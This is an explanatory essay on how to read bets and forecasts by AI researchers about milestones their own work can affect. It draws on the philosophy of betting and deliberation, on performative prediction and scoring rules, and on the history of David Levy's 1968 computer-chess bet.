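# How to read bets and forecasts by AI researchers on milestones their own work affects

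## What a bet says about belief when the bettor can affect the outcome

AI researchers and the heads of AI companies sometimes bet money on when AI will reach a milestone, and much more often make public forecasts. A milestone here is a stated capability or release that either arrives by a given date or does not, such as a program beating a strong chess player within ten years or a company putting a new model on sale before the end of June. Researchers have made such bets since at least 1968. Outsiders are interested in the odds because the people offering them know the work from the inside, but many of these people also do the work, pay for it or decide when it ships. Their odds may reflect what they know, but may equally reflect what they plan to do, loyalty to an employer, or a hope of influencing others.

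Philosophers of probability have long disagreed about how much the bets a person will accept reveal about their beliefs. The standard method of inferring beliefs from bets works tolerably well for events the bettor can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather, but fails for the bettor's own actions. Most AI milestones fall somewhere between these cases, so it helps to know where the method fails and how much of it still applies.

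### From odds to a probability

A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Suppose someone agrees to risk $90 on a milestone in order to win $110. If their credence is p, they expect to gain 110 × p and to lose 90 × (1 − p). The two amounts are equal when p is 90/200, or 45%. This is the break-even probability of the bet, the probability at which it neither gains nor loses on average:

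break-even probability = amount risked ÷ (amount risked + amount to be won)

If someone cares only about the money, accepting this bet means they think the milestone is at least 45% likely, and refusing it means they think it is at most 45% likely. Either answer gives only a bound. To get a single number, an observer has to find the price at which the person is equally willing to take either side of the bet. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, uses the same figures, a ticket that costs 90 and pays 200, and calls the resulting .45 the person's betting rate.

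The idea of measuring people's beliefs by their bets, rather than by asking them, owes most to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses his 1926 essay at length. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far the person is prepared to act on it, and rejected measuring it by the strength of the feeling that accompanies it. A bet is a small, well-defined action, and exaggerating can lose the bettor money. Suppose an executive says a milestone is 90% likely but will not risk $80 to win $20 on it. At a credence of 90%, that bet earns $10 on average (a gain of $18 against a loss of $8), so the refusal needs explaining.

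People may refuse to risk $80 to win $20 for reasons unrelated to how likely they think they are to win. They may dislike gambling, or feel the loss of $80 more than the gain of $20. They may also suspect that whoever offers the bet knows something they don't, and Rabinowicz points out that the theory of measuring belief by betting assumes they have no such suspicion. Small stakes and an offer from a disinterested party reduce these problems, but neither helps when the bettor controls the outcome.

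### A bet on one's own act

A hypothetical manager can release a finished model this week or next week, and waiting is worth $4,000 more to them. Someone offers them a bet in which they risk $10,000 to win $5,000 if the model comes out this week. The manager should accept and release the model this week, which leaves them $1,000 better off than declining and waiting. If they were instead offered a bet that risked $4,000 to win $2,000, the winnings wouldn't cover the $4,000 they would lose by releasing early, so they would decline and wait.

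Both bets have a break-even probability of two thirds. Judged by credence alone, both are worth taking if the manager's credence is above two thirds and neither is if it is below, so no credence can explain why the manager took one and refused the other. The manager decided by weighing the size of the gain against how much they minded releasing early. An observer who inferred a credence of at least 67% from the first bet would have wrongly treated the manager's choice as a measure of belief.

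The numbers follow an example that Rabinowicz gives while reconstructing an argument the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made in 1977 in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*. Spohn's argument assumes that the manager is sure to follow through after betting, but Rabinowicz shows that it doesn't need this assumption. Before the offer, the manager thinks an early release unlikely. The bet is offered to measure that probability, but the offer itself makes an early release likely, because the manager will probably accept the bet and then release early to win it.

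### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Spohn and the American philosopher Isaac Levi went further, concluding from cases like this that people still deciding what to do should not assign any probability to their own options. The usual slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction." The argument for it is careful, though the view sounds odd because people often predict their own behaviour.

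In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers someone who must choose between a and b and prefers a. Suppose this person is offered a bet that pays $100 if they choose a. At any price below $100, taking the bet and choosing a is better than choosing a without the bet. Their fair price is therefore $100, and their betting rate on a is 100%. If credence equals betting rate, they are certain that they will choose a. But on Levi's view, an option that a person is certain not to take is no longer open to them, so a is the only option left. A theory of rational choice then has no options to rule out, which makes it empty. Levi avoids this result by denying that the person has any credence about which option they will choose. Spohn also gave a shorter argument that an act's probability plays no role in the decision, because people choose the act they like best however probable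 it is.

The critics attack different steps. Rabinowicz objects to the step from the package to the bet. Someone willing to choose a and bet on it may not be willing to take the bet alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but not want to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi answers that there is no room for such doubt when the person controls both parts. Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating person has no betting rate for their own options, but denies that they therefore have no credence. He argues that when the offer of a bet alters the probability, a person can have a credence without a betting rate. He also sketches a bet that might avoid the problem, in which the person agrees to a price without knowing which side they will have to take, and so gains no new motive either way. He admits that such ignorance is rare in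 practice.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also denies that a person's credence is the same as their betting rate. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it and his confidence would collapse. He disputes other steps in Levi's argument too. He holds that rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, and that someone who is certain they won't order the white wine can still order it.

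James Joyce (2002) argues in *Levi on causal decision theory* that the error again lies in the model of measurement. The failure of bets shows that people's credences about their own decisions are hard to measure, but leaves open whether people have them. Joyce also disputes the claim that these credences have no function. In his account, a person's belief about their own decision is self-fulfilling, because becoming sure that they will do something is part of how they come to do it. Such beliefs help explain why the action happens, but they are not a reason to do it.

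Liu and Price think that much of this quarrel is about words. Joyce counts forming an intention as a way of forming a belief, while Ramsey and Levi keep the two apart, and with that difference clear, their positions look very similar. That seems broadly right, and the common ground is more useful than the dispute for anyone interpreting odds. Nobody in this debate argues that the price of a bet on a choice the bettor has yet to make measures the bettor's credence, although they disagree about whether the bettor has such a credence at all.

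### AI milestones as a mixed case

Few AI milestones are things a person can simply decide to do, the way they can decide to release a finished model. A laboratory head can decide to train a larger system, but whether it proves a theorem depends on whether the method works and whether colleagues find the bugs. Being first also depends on rivals. The head's own influence is spread over many later choices about staff, computing power and deadlines. Rabinowicz notes that even Levi accepts that people can predict their own later choices, provided those choices do not depend on the one they are making now.

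Being only partly in control doesn't make the problem disappear, however. Take a project whose leader has yet to announce whether it will get its money. Everyone involved agrees that it has a 60% chance of reaching its milestone with funding and a 10% chance without. A junior researcher, who has no say in the matter, thinks the leader 70% likely to fund it. The junior researcher should then put the chance of success at

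0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 42% + 3% = 45%.

A leader who has privately decided to fund the project should say 60%. That is 15 points higher than the forecast of someone who agrees with the leader on how hard the problem is and what money can do for it, but doesn't know about the decision. The difference comes entirely from that knowledge.

| Speaker | Chance given to funding | Chance given to success | Break-even bet |
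|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 70% | 45% | risk $90 to win $110 |
| Leader who has decided to fund | 100% | 60% | risk $120 to win $80 |
| Leader who has decided against | 0% | 10% | risk $20 to win $180 |
| Leader who is still deciding | disputed | 60% with funding, 10% without | none that both sides of the dispute would accept |

The two could even bet against each other. At even odds, $100 against $100, the leader backs success and expects to gain $20. The junior researcher backs failure and expects to gain $10. An onlooker would take this for a disagreement about AI, when in truth one party has information about a budget and the other does not. (A cautious junior researcher would wonder why the leader was so keen to bet, and would move towards 60%.)

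The case of the undecided leader is where the philosophical dispute starts to matter. Rabinowicz observes in a note that the ban on predicting one's own choice, if it holds, spreads to every event whose probability depends on that choice. The reason is arithmetical. Anyone who knows the two chances of success can work backwards from the overall figure to the chance of funding:

(45% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 10%) = 70%.

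An undecided leader who gives the milestone a 45% chance has in effect given a 70% chance to a decision the leader has yet to make. On Spohn and Levi's view, people should not assign probabilities to their own choices while deciding, so such a leader should give no overall figure for the milestone. Hájek treats the ban's spread from choices to their outcomes as a reason to doubt it. In his example, his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq for a holiday, so while he is choosing, the ban would also forbid him to estimate how likely she is to worry.

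Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, would let the leader give a number. In this account, the probabilities that people assign to their own acts while deliberating are predictions of what they will do, and these shift as one option comes to look better than another. A leader who is evenly torn about funding the project should therefore say 35%, and the figure climbs to 60% as the leader warms to the idea, without any news from the laboratory. So even if Joyce is right, an outsider who sees a leader's forecast change cannot assume that anything has changed in the research.

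The same forecast can also reflect very different views of the technology, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. One leader might say 60% because the money is committed but the research is uncertain. Another might say 60% because the research looks 85% likely to succeed with funding and 10% likely without it, and a board that has yet to vote is two-thirds likely to approve the money.

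### Odds conditional on the decision

Much of the difficulty goes away if the bettor quotes odds on success given that the project is funded. The corresponding bet stands only if the leader funds the project, and otherwise both sides take their money back. Suppose the bettor risks R to win G, gives the project a chance s of success with funding, and gives the funding a chance f. The bet's average gain is

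f × [s × G − (1 − s) × R].

As long as f is above zero, this equals zero exactly when s equals R ÷ (R + G), which doesn't depend on the chance of funding. The junior researcher and the leader should both quote 60%, and so should an undecided leader, even with no opinion about what the decision will be. If two people still quote different conditional odds, they probably disagree about the research.

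Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept this. Ramsey, in a passage that Liu and Price quote, held that a person can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having a definite degree of belief in the act. Levi keeps the probabilities of consequences given the option chosen. A person cannot choose sensibly without some idea of what each option would lead to.

Some of the difficulty remains, because the leader goes on making choices after the money arrives, and a bet on success may give the leader a motive to push harder. "Funded" also needs a definition, since the odds of success differ between a nominal budget and a full one. A funding decision can also be evidence about a project's chances as well as a cause of its success. If leaders mostly fund projects whose pilot studies went well, a junior researcher who hears that a project was funded learns something about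 the pilot, and the junior researcher's 60% partly reflects that. Liu and Price explain that Joyce uses a separate notation for what a person believes an act will cause, as distinct from what it would indicate. A leader who has already seen the pilot results should care about what funding will cause, and an outsider who wants to know how much difference the money makes should ask for the forecaster's belief about that.

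### Forecast, intention and target

So far every speaker has given a probability, but company leaders more often say something like "the system will pass the test by December", a statement that can serve at least three purposes.

When researchers bet on a milestone their own work affects, the bet can express a forecast, which is an evidence-based claim about how likely the milestone is. It can also express an intention, meaning that they have decided to reach the milestone, or to try. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates predictions from decisions by the question each settles: whether you will do something, or whether to do it. The reasons for a prediction are signs that you will do it, while the reasons for a decision are whatever makes the act worth doing. A tennis player may expect to lose because the opponent is better, or may decide to lose to save strength for a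 later match. In both cases the player believes they will lose and would say so in the same words.

The sentence can also state a target, a date or result that an organisation makes public and directs its resources towards. A target is a tool for coordinating people, and a company may sensibly choose one it expects to miss. The leader who funds the project above could, without contradiction, set December as the target, intend to do everything possible to meet it, and still forecast a 40% chance of failure.

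A forecast, an intention and a target differ in what a miss shows. If December passes without success, a forecaster who said 95% should explain the miss, though a single miss does not prove that the figure was unreasonable. A person who only stated an intention may have failed to carry it out, or may have dropped it for good reasons. Liu and Price, borrowing terms from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, say that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world fit it. When an organisation misses a target, it is natural to ask whether it really committed its resources to the target, and whether it implied that the date was also its best estimate.

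Real statements often mix prediction with decision, and Hieronymi argues that there is nothing improper in that. People can be sure that they will take a job and still have to decide to take it, and their confidence that they will stick to a hard course may be part of why they choose it. She also distinguishes how certain an outcome is from how far it depends on the speaker, a difference that talk about "inside knowledge" tends to blur. A patient with a 30% risk of an unpreventable illness faces an uncertain outcome and has no control over it, while someone who is certain to accept a job has full control over whether they do. The junior researcher's position is close to the patient's, and a chief executive who announces the release date of a finished product is closer to the person accepting the job.

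People can also intend to do something while expecting that they won't. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, a stock example in philosophy, who has every reason to write a review but knows from experience that it won't get written. Similarly, if a company has missed its last five deadlines, its honest forecast for the sixth should be later than its plan. Hieronymi mentions that such a person could make a side bet to raise the stakes and get the work done. A bet made for that purpose is a poor guide to what the bettor believed beforehand, because it was meant to change the odds.

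When it is unclear whether a speaker is forecasting or announcing a target, a few follow-up questions help. What probability would they put on December? What would that probability be if the project got no further money or staff? Would they change the date because of a bad experimental result, or because of a change of priorities? Someone who was forecasting can answer the first question with a number, while someone who was announcing a target may never have considered it.

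## How influence and reputation change the odds a person offers

An insider who gives a probability for December, and means it as a forecast, may still give a different number from an equally expert outsider. If insiders win bets on a milestone more often than outsiders do, there are four possible explanations.

### Four links between the odds and the outcome

One possibility is private knowledge. The bettor has seen an unpublished test result, and the bet passes some of that information to anyone watching.

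Selection also affects the odds researchers offer, because people choose to work on what they believe in. If credences in a milestone are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a field, the average is 50%. If everyone above 60% then joins the laboratory pursuing the milestone, a poll of the laboratory will find an average of 80%, even though nobody inside knows anything that the people outside don't.

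The other two links are effort and announcement. A researcher with money or pride at stake may work harder. When other people hear about the bet, investors may put in money, engineers may apply for jobs, rivals may speed up, and regulators may take an interest.

A bet changes the outcome only through effort or announcement. If the bet reflects private knowledge or selection, the milestone would arrive on the same day without it. The researcher's work may matter a great deal to the milestone, but they would have done that work anyway.

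Imagining the bet under different conditions helps tell the links apart. A secret bet can't influence anyone else, and a one-dollar bet gives the bettor little reason to work harder. If a researcher would offer the same odds in secret and for a dollar, the odds reflect knowledge or selection. The researcher's earlier confidence helps separate those two, because someone who was just as confident before joining the laboratory has probably not learned much there that bears on the question.

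### How much a bet rewards effort

The strength of the effort link is easy to calculate. Suppose a bettor wins G if the milestone arrives and loses R if it doesn't. Each percentage point they add to its probability makes them one point more likely to win G and one point less likely to lose R. A person's influence is the difference between the milestone's probability if they do all they can for it and its probability if they do all they can against it. So the most that the bet can reward them for helping, compared with obstructing, is

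incentive = influence × (amount won + amount lost).

In an even $1,000 bet, the two stakes add up to $2,000. For illustration, a junior researcher might have an influence of 0.02 and a chief executive 0.5. Full effort would then gain the junior researcher an average of 0.02 × $2,000 = $40, and the chief executive $1,000.

These figures are upper limits, because few people would otherwise be obstructing their own project, and someone who already works as hard as they can has no effort to add. The odds don't affect the incentive. Risking $100 to win $1,900 rewards effort as much as the even bet does, because the difference between winning and losing is $2,000 in both cases. A person who bets against their own project has an equally large incentive to hold it back.

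Effort also changes the odds that a person will accept. Suppose a researcher thinks a milestone is 45% likely, and that a weekend of extra testing would raise this to 55%. They would want $100 to give up the weekend, so whether a bet makes the testing worthwhile depends on the size of the bet.

| Total at stake (won + lost) | What the extra 10 points are worth | Does the researcher work the weekend? | Highest break-even probability they accept |
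|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | no | 45% |
| $2,000 | $200 | yes | 50% |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | yes | 54.5% |

Bigger stakes can make a bet on the weather a better guide to belief, because a careless forecast loses more money. But a researcher who can affect the outcome may decide to work the weekend to win a large bet. The odds they offer will then reflect what they believe after making that decision, rather than what they believed before the offer. A $200 bet that wouldn't change their plans is a better measure of the earlier belief.

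Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that research on rewarding forecasters generally assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome. They add that only a few authors have studied people who forecast an event and then manipulate it.

### Reputation as the larger stake

The chief executive would be very unlikely to rush or delay a release for $1,000, which is a trivial sum to them. Suppose that being right rather than wrong about the milestone is worth $10 million to them in standing, share price and ease of raising money. The same formula gives an incentive of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, which is 5,000 times as large as the incentive from the bet. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a cash bet of this size about how hard the chief executive will push.

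Reputation also affects which forecasts people make in public. The break-even calculation is the same as for a bet, with reputation in place of money. A startup founder whose misses are soon forgotten might gain nine units of reputation from a hit and lose one from a miss, so the founder will make the forecast at any credence above 10%. A professor who would gain one unit and lose four needs a credence above 80%. If both think the milestone is 50% likely, the founder will forecast it publicly and the professor will say nothing. A reader who counts public forecasts will wrongly conclude that founders are more optimistic than professors.

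Some of the benefit of a public bet comes when it is announced, whether or not the milestone is ever reached. An executive who thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of being reached and bets $1,000 on it at even odds loses $400 on average. If the display of confidence helps recruit one good engineer, $400 is a low price. I would therefore give less weight to a small public bet by someone who is raising money than to the same bet made privately.

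### Forecasts that stay correct once published

Announcing a forecast raises a different problem, because the forecaster has to allow for how people will react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. A forecast can also make itself come true. Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), was a run on a bank.

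Few forecasts completely determine whether an event happens, so a definition based on changes in probability is more useful. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a forecast self-fulfilling if announcing it raises the probability of the event, and self-frustrating (here, self-defeating) if announcing it lowers that probability.

Two replies to Morgenstern came a generation later, in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both argued that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast and still be right. Let f(q) be the probability of a milestone after someone publishes the forecast q. The forecast is self-consistent if f(q) = q, meaning that it is still correct after publication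 has had its effect.

Suppose a confident forecast attracts money and staff to a project, so that announcing a probability q makes the actual chance of success f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. An honest forecast matches the chance of success it produces, so q = 0.2 + 0.6q, which gives q = 0.5. If a confident forecast instead alarms regulators, who slow the project down, so that f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q, the honest forecast is still 50%. But an executive who announces 90% will produce a 74% chance of success in the self-fulfilling case and a 26% chance in the self-defeating one.

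Simon's argument that such a forecast exists can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the probability it produces.

Finding the point is harder. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that the forecaster must know the whole function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the regulator example, the honest figure is 50% if the regulators fully believe the forecast and 80% if they ignore it. If they react half as strongly as they would with full belief, f(q) is 0.8 − 0.3q and the honest figure is about 62%. An executive who understands the research perfectly could still be wrong by 30 points after misjudging the regulators' reaction.

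There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. Even if the newspaper's 90% proves well calibrated, readers can't conclude that a run was likely before the newspaper printed it.

A forecast can also affect the outcome in a way that leaves no correct forecast. Suppose a regulator pauses a project whenever its leader puts the chance of success above 50%, and the project succeeds if and only if there is no pause. Any forecast above 50% then guarantees failure, and any other forecast guarantees success, so no forecast is correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a pandemic version, in which a forecast of many infections prompts the measures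 that prevent them. It is less clear how often this happens outside such examples. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct forecast does exist in most self-defeating cases.

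Conditional forecasts, which removed much of the difficulty with undecided leaders, also help here. The project leader can correctly say that success is certain without a pause and failure is certain with one. Boeken and colleagues show that this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the event it is conditional on. Odds of success "if the board funds us" would not meet this condition if publishing them also brought in recruits.

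Whether forecasts about AI are mostly self-fulfilling or self-defeating is an empirical question, and elections offer some evidence. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to support a party when they learned it was gaining in the polls. The experiment found no sympathy vote for parties that were losing. Investors and engineers may similarly be drawn to a confident laboratory, but regulators and rivals have different reasons to react.

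### Why a good score can reward a bad forecast

Forecasters often earn their reputation through a record of accuracy, and a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. When a forecast can't affect the event, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true credence. When it can, the expected score is

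f(q) × (1 − q)² + (1 − f(q)) × q².

For the two examples, this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q) in the self-fulfilling case and 0.8 − 2.2q(1 − q) in the self-defeating case.

| Forecast | Self-fulfilling: resulting probability | Expected Brier score | Self-defeating: resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | 80% | 0.800 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 |
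| 90% | 74% | 0.218 | 26% | 0.602 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 | 20% | 0.800 |

In the self-fulfilling case, the only honest forecast, 50%, gets the worst score, because even a perfect forecaster scores badly on events as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster who cares only about the score will announce 0% or 100% and be wrong by 20 points either way. Such an extreme forecast makes the event more predictable, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it. In the self-defeating case, an extreme forecast makes the opposite outcome more likely, so 50% scores best.

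Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a starker example. The event's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, apart from a small jump at 50%. A forecaster who switches randomly between 50% and slightly above it will be right on average but have an expected squared error of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for one who forecasts 0% or 100%.

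Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. Under a strictly proper rule, honesty is the only best policy when forecasts can't affect events. But for each such rule, the best-scoring forecast isn't self-consistent in some situations, and under fairly mild assumptions it almost never is. In the self-defeating example above, the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent only because the honest forecast happens to be exactly 50%. If f(q) is 0.9 − 0.6q instead, the honest forecast is 56.3%, but the best-scoring one is 54.5%, which produces a true probability of 57.3%.

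The errors can be much larger than that when forecasts are self-fulfilling. If each point added to the forecast adds half a point to the probability, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by as much as 25 points. The two-outcome simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues cover only self-fulfilling forecasts, so they don't show how large the errors get for self-defeating ones.

The direction of the error depends on how people react. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models two cases. In the first, the probability moves towards the forecast, so forecasters exaggerate. Suppose the event is 60% likely and the probability moves 40% of the way to whatever the forecaster says. The honest forecast is 60%, but a forecast of 80% scores best and raises the true probability to 68%. In the second case, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, so forecasters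 give less extreme numbers.

Chan's remedy is an audit that penalises forecasters for straying from the true probability. A moderately expensive audit brings the 80% in this example down to 64%. Damage to a forecaster's reputation usually can't replace the audit, because the audit requires finding out the true probability and the public tends to see only whether the milestone arrived.

### Scoring rules that discourage steering

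Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no question, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. The rule is hard to use because the rewards have to vary enormously. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds, but only cents near one half. No rule can do this for three or more possible outcomes, so the method could in principle work for "will this system pass the test by December?" but not for a forecast that spreads its probability over several years.

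Forecasters can also be tempted to misreport conditional forecasts, because they can influence which condition comes true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that fits a research board well. The board will choose whichever of two plans looks better. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If they are honest, the board picks A and their expected score is −0.69. If they falsely give A a 20% chance, the board picks B, the worse plan, and their expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

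Hudson's solution is to score two or more forecasters against each other. If one steers the board to a more predictable plan, the others' scores improve as well, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering. Hudson proves that the board can then identify the best plan if every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but experts disagree about AI milestones. If two forecasters give different probabilities and each receives the difference between their Brier scores, they have in effect made a bet with each other, and either one could profit by helping or hindering the project afterwards.

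Boeken and colleagues consider another approach, which is to pay the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out for the person making it and partly for accuracy, using a suitably scaled score. Company shares are a crude version of the first part. They give an employee a reason to tell the board the truth about which plan is better, but may also give the employee a reason to exaggerate to investors.

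### What a correct forecast is worth as evidence

Nobody designs incentives for the forecasts a chief executive makes at a conference, so outsiders mostly have to judge them by their results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when forecasts affect events, a forecaster can predict well either by learning how things stand or by steering them towards the forecast. A run of correct forecasts may therefore reflect the forecaster's knowledge or their influence.

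Kopec calculates how this changes the value of a correct forecast as evidence. In one example, three voters will each toss a coin to choose between two candidates, X and Y. An analyst suspects that the first voter will choose X and predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X's victory is three times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. If the analyst announces the prediction and this persuades the second voter to choose X, the victory is only twice as likely, so it supports the suspicion less. In other versions of the example, the announcement makes X's victory stronger evidence for the suspicion, or even evidence against it.

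The same reasoning applies to a laboratory whose leader publicly predicts that a project will succeed because the research is promising. Suppose that, without the announcement, the project has an 80% chance of success if the research is promising and a 20% chance if it isn't. Success is then four times as likely if the research is promising. Now suppose the announcement brings in enough money and talent to raise those chances to 90% and 50%. Success is now only 1.8 times as likely if the research is promising, so it is much weaker evidence that the leader was right. Failure becomes slightly stronger evidence that the leader was wrong, because it is now five times as likely if the research isn't promising, compared with four times without the announcement.

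## Two early bets between researchers, on chess in 1968 and neural networks in 1995

In August 1968 John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading AI researcher, lost a friendly game of chess at a party in Edinburgh. The winner, David Levy, was the Scottish chess champion and a programming assistant at Glasgow University. McCarthy said that Levy might be able to beat him, but within ten years a computer program would beat Levy. Levy thought this was nonsense and offered to bet against it.

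The bet ran for the full ten years, and several people who joined it could affect the result. One of them planned to help write the winning program. Levy had the most influence, because McCarthy could win only if a program beat Levy himself.

### The bet and its later entrants

The fullest account is the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), an interview by Monty Newborn, an old friend of Levy's who organised computer chess tournaments. A few weeks before the party, Levy had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok wrote in the early 1960s. He thought McCarthy was too fond of his own science to see how hard chess was. Levy, who earned £895 a year, proposed a bet of £500 and didn't expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called over to their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Michie asked to take half of the bet against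 Levy, and McCarthy took the other half.

Levy gave the same stake (then worth $1,250) and the same split in a much earlier account of the evening, *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). The main terms are therefore fairly reliable, though both accounts are Levy's. The bettors shook hands, set the end of August 1978 as the deadline and wrote nothing down.

The bet was at even odds, so agreeing to it shows only that McCarthy and Michie thought a program had at least a 50% chance of beating Levy by the deadline, and that Levy thought it had at most a 50% chance. By Levy's account, both sides were much more confident than that.

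Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, revealed a little more about how likely he thought success was. At another of Michie's workshops, probably in 1969, Levy invited him to join the bet, and Papert replied that he would bet on five years rather than ten. Anyone willing to take even odds on five years should think success in that time at least 50% likely. If the programs' chances were the same every year, success within ten years would then be at least 75% likely, because the programs would have to fail in two five-year periods in a row. If Levy had cared only about the money, he would have preferred the five-year bet, which gave the programs less time, but he declined it as unfair to Papert. They settled on £250 at ten years.

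Ed Kozdrowicki joined the bet in 1971 or later, at one of the annual American computer chess championships where Levy was master of ceremonies. Kozdrowicki was competing there with a program called COKO, so his own work could affect the outcome of the bet.

| Bettor against Levy | Joined | Stake | Connection with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | 1968 | £250 | leading AI researcher |
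| Donald Michie | 1968, raised about 1974 | £250, then £500 | planned to develop a chess program |
| Seymour Papert | about 1969 | £250 | AI researcher |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | 1971 or later | £250 | co-wrote a competing program |

By the middle of the 1970s Levy stood to win or lose £1,250, about 17 months' pay at his 1968 salary.

### Michie's side bet

Around 1974 Michie telephoned Levy and asked to double his stake to £500. He also wanted a side bet that, if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had developed or helped to develop. Levy took both bets. He understood that Michie planned to work on chess programming, alone or as head of a team, and that Michie was very confident of his ideas.

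Michie could have doubled the stake for several reasons, such as seeing other people's programs improve or having more money to spare. The side bet is much harder to explain unless he planned to work on a chess program, because if he never worked on one, he would lose the side bet whenever a program beat Levy.

Some invented figures show how the two bets fit together. Suppose Michie thought that other people's programs had a 20% chance of beating Levy by the deadline, and that his own would have a 45% chance if he built it. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one program succeeds is

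1 − (0.80 × 0.55) = 56%.

With Michie's project, the chance that a program beats Levy is 56%, so the even-odds bet against Levy is slightly favourable. Without it, the chance is 20% and the bet is a bad one. The side bet depends on how often the winning program would be Michie's. He succeeds alone 36% of the time (0.45 × 0.80), and both he and a rival succeed 9% of the time. If he gets there first in half of the cases where both succeed, his program wins 40.5% of the time. Dividing by 56% gives about a 72% chance that a program which beats Levy is his. At even odds the side bet is also favourable, but only if he goes ahead with the project.

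So the side bet was evidence of a plan, and the odds reflected a forecast of how well the plan would go. An outsider would have been wrong to take the doubled stake as good news about chess programs in 1974, because in the example Michie never gives the existing programs more than a 20% chance. Levy might also have asked what Michie knew, as the cautious junior researcher did when a project leader was keen to bet, but he was so confident that he was delighted to have more money at stake.

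Michie may also have made the bet to commit himself, as a procrastinator might bet on finishing a review. If so, he could have been less confident before the telephone call than the odds imply. Levy recalled that Michie was very confident, which counts against this, but he was describing his impression of a friend from three decades earlier.

A side bet like this complicates cooperation. Levy doesn't give its size, but suppose it was £250 at even odds. Michie would gain £750 if his own program beat Levy, gain £250 if a rival's program did, and lose £500 if none did. He would therefore have a reason to help other programmers if his own project was going badly, but to keep his best ideas to himself if it was going well. Levy thought the programs kept improving mainly because programmers exchanged ideas at tournaments.

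The strongest challenger came from David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. No program beat Levy by the deadline, so there was no winning program for the side bet to apply to.

### Levy's influence as the opponent

Levy could have deliberately lost a match to a weak program, or he could have refused to play at all, since under the terms he describes he won the bet if no program had beaten him by the deadline. His influence, the gap between those two extremes, was therefore close to 1, although he hadn't written any of the programs. He stood to win or lose £1,250, so the formula gives him an incentive of up to £2,500 to use that influence against the programs.

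Refusing every challenge would almost certainly have damaged his reputation, however, and the matches brought him publicity and fees. In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he says he saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977, when the program Chess 4.5 began to do well. He also played several two-game matches before the final one. Ginger_GM puts the number at three in *The History of Computer Chess*. Levy remembers winning the first game each time, which made the second unnecessary.

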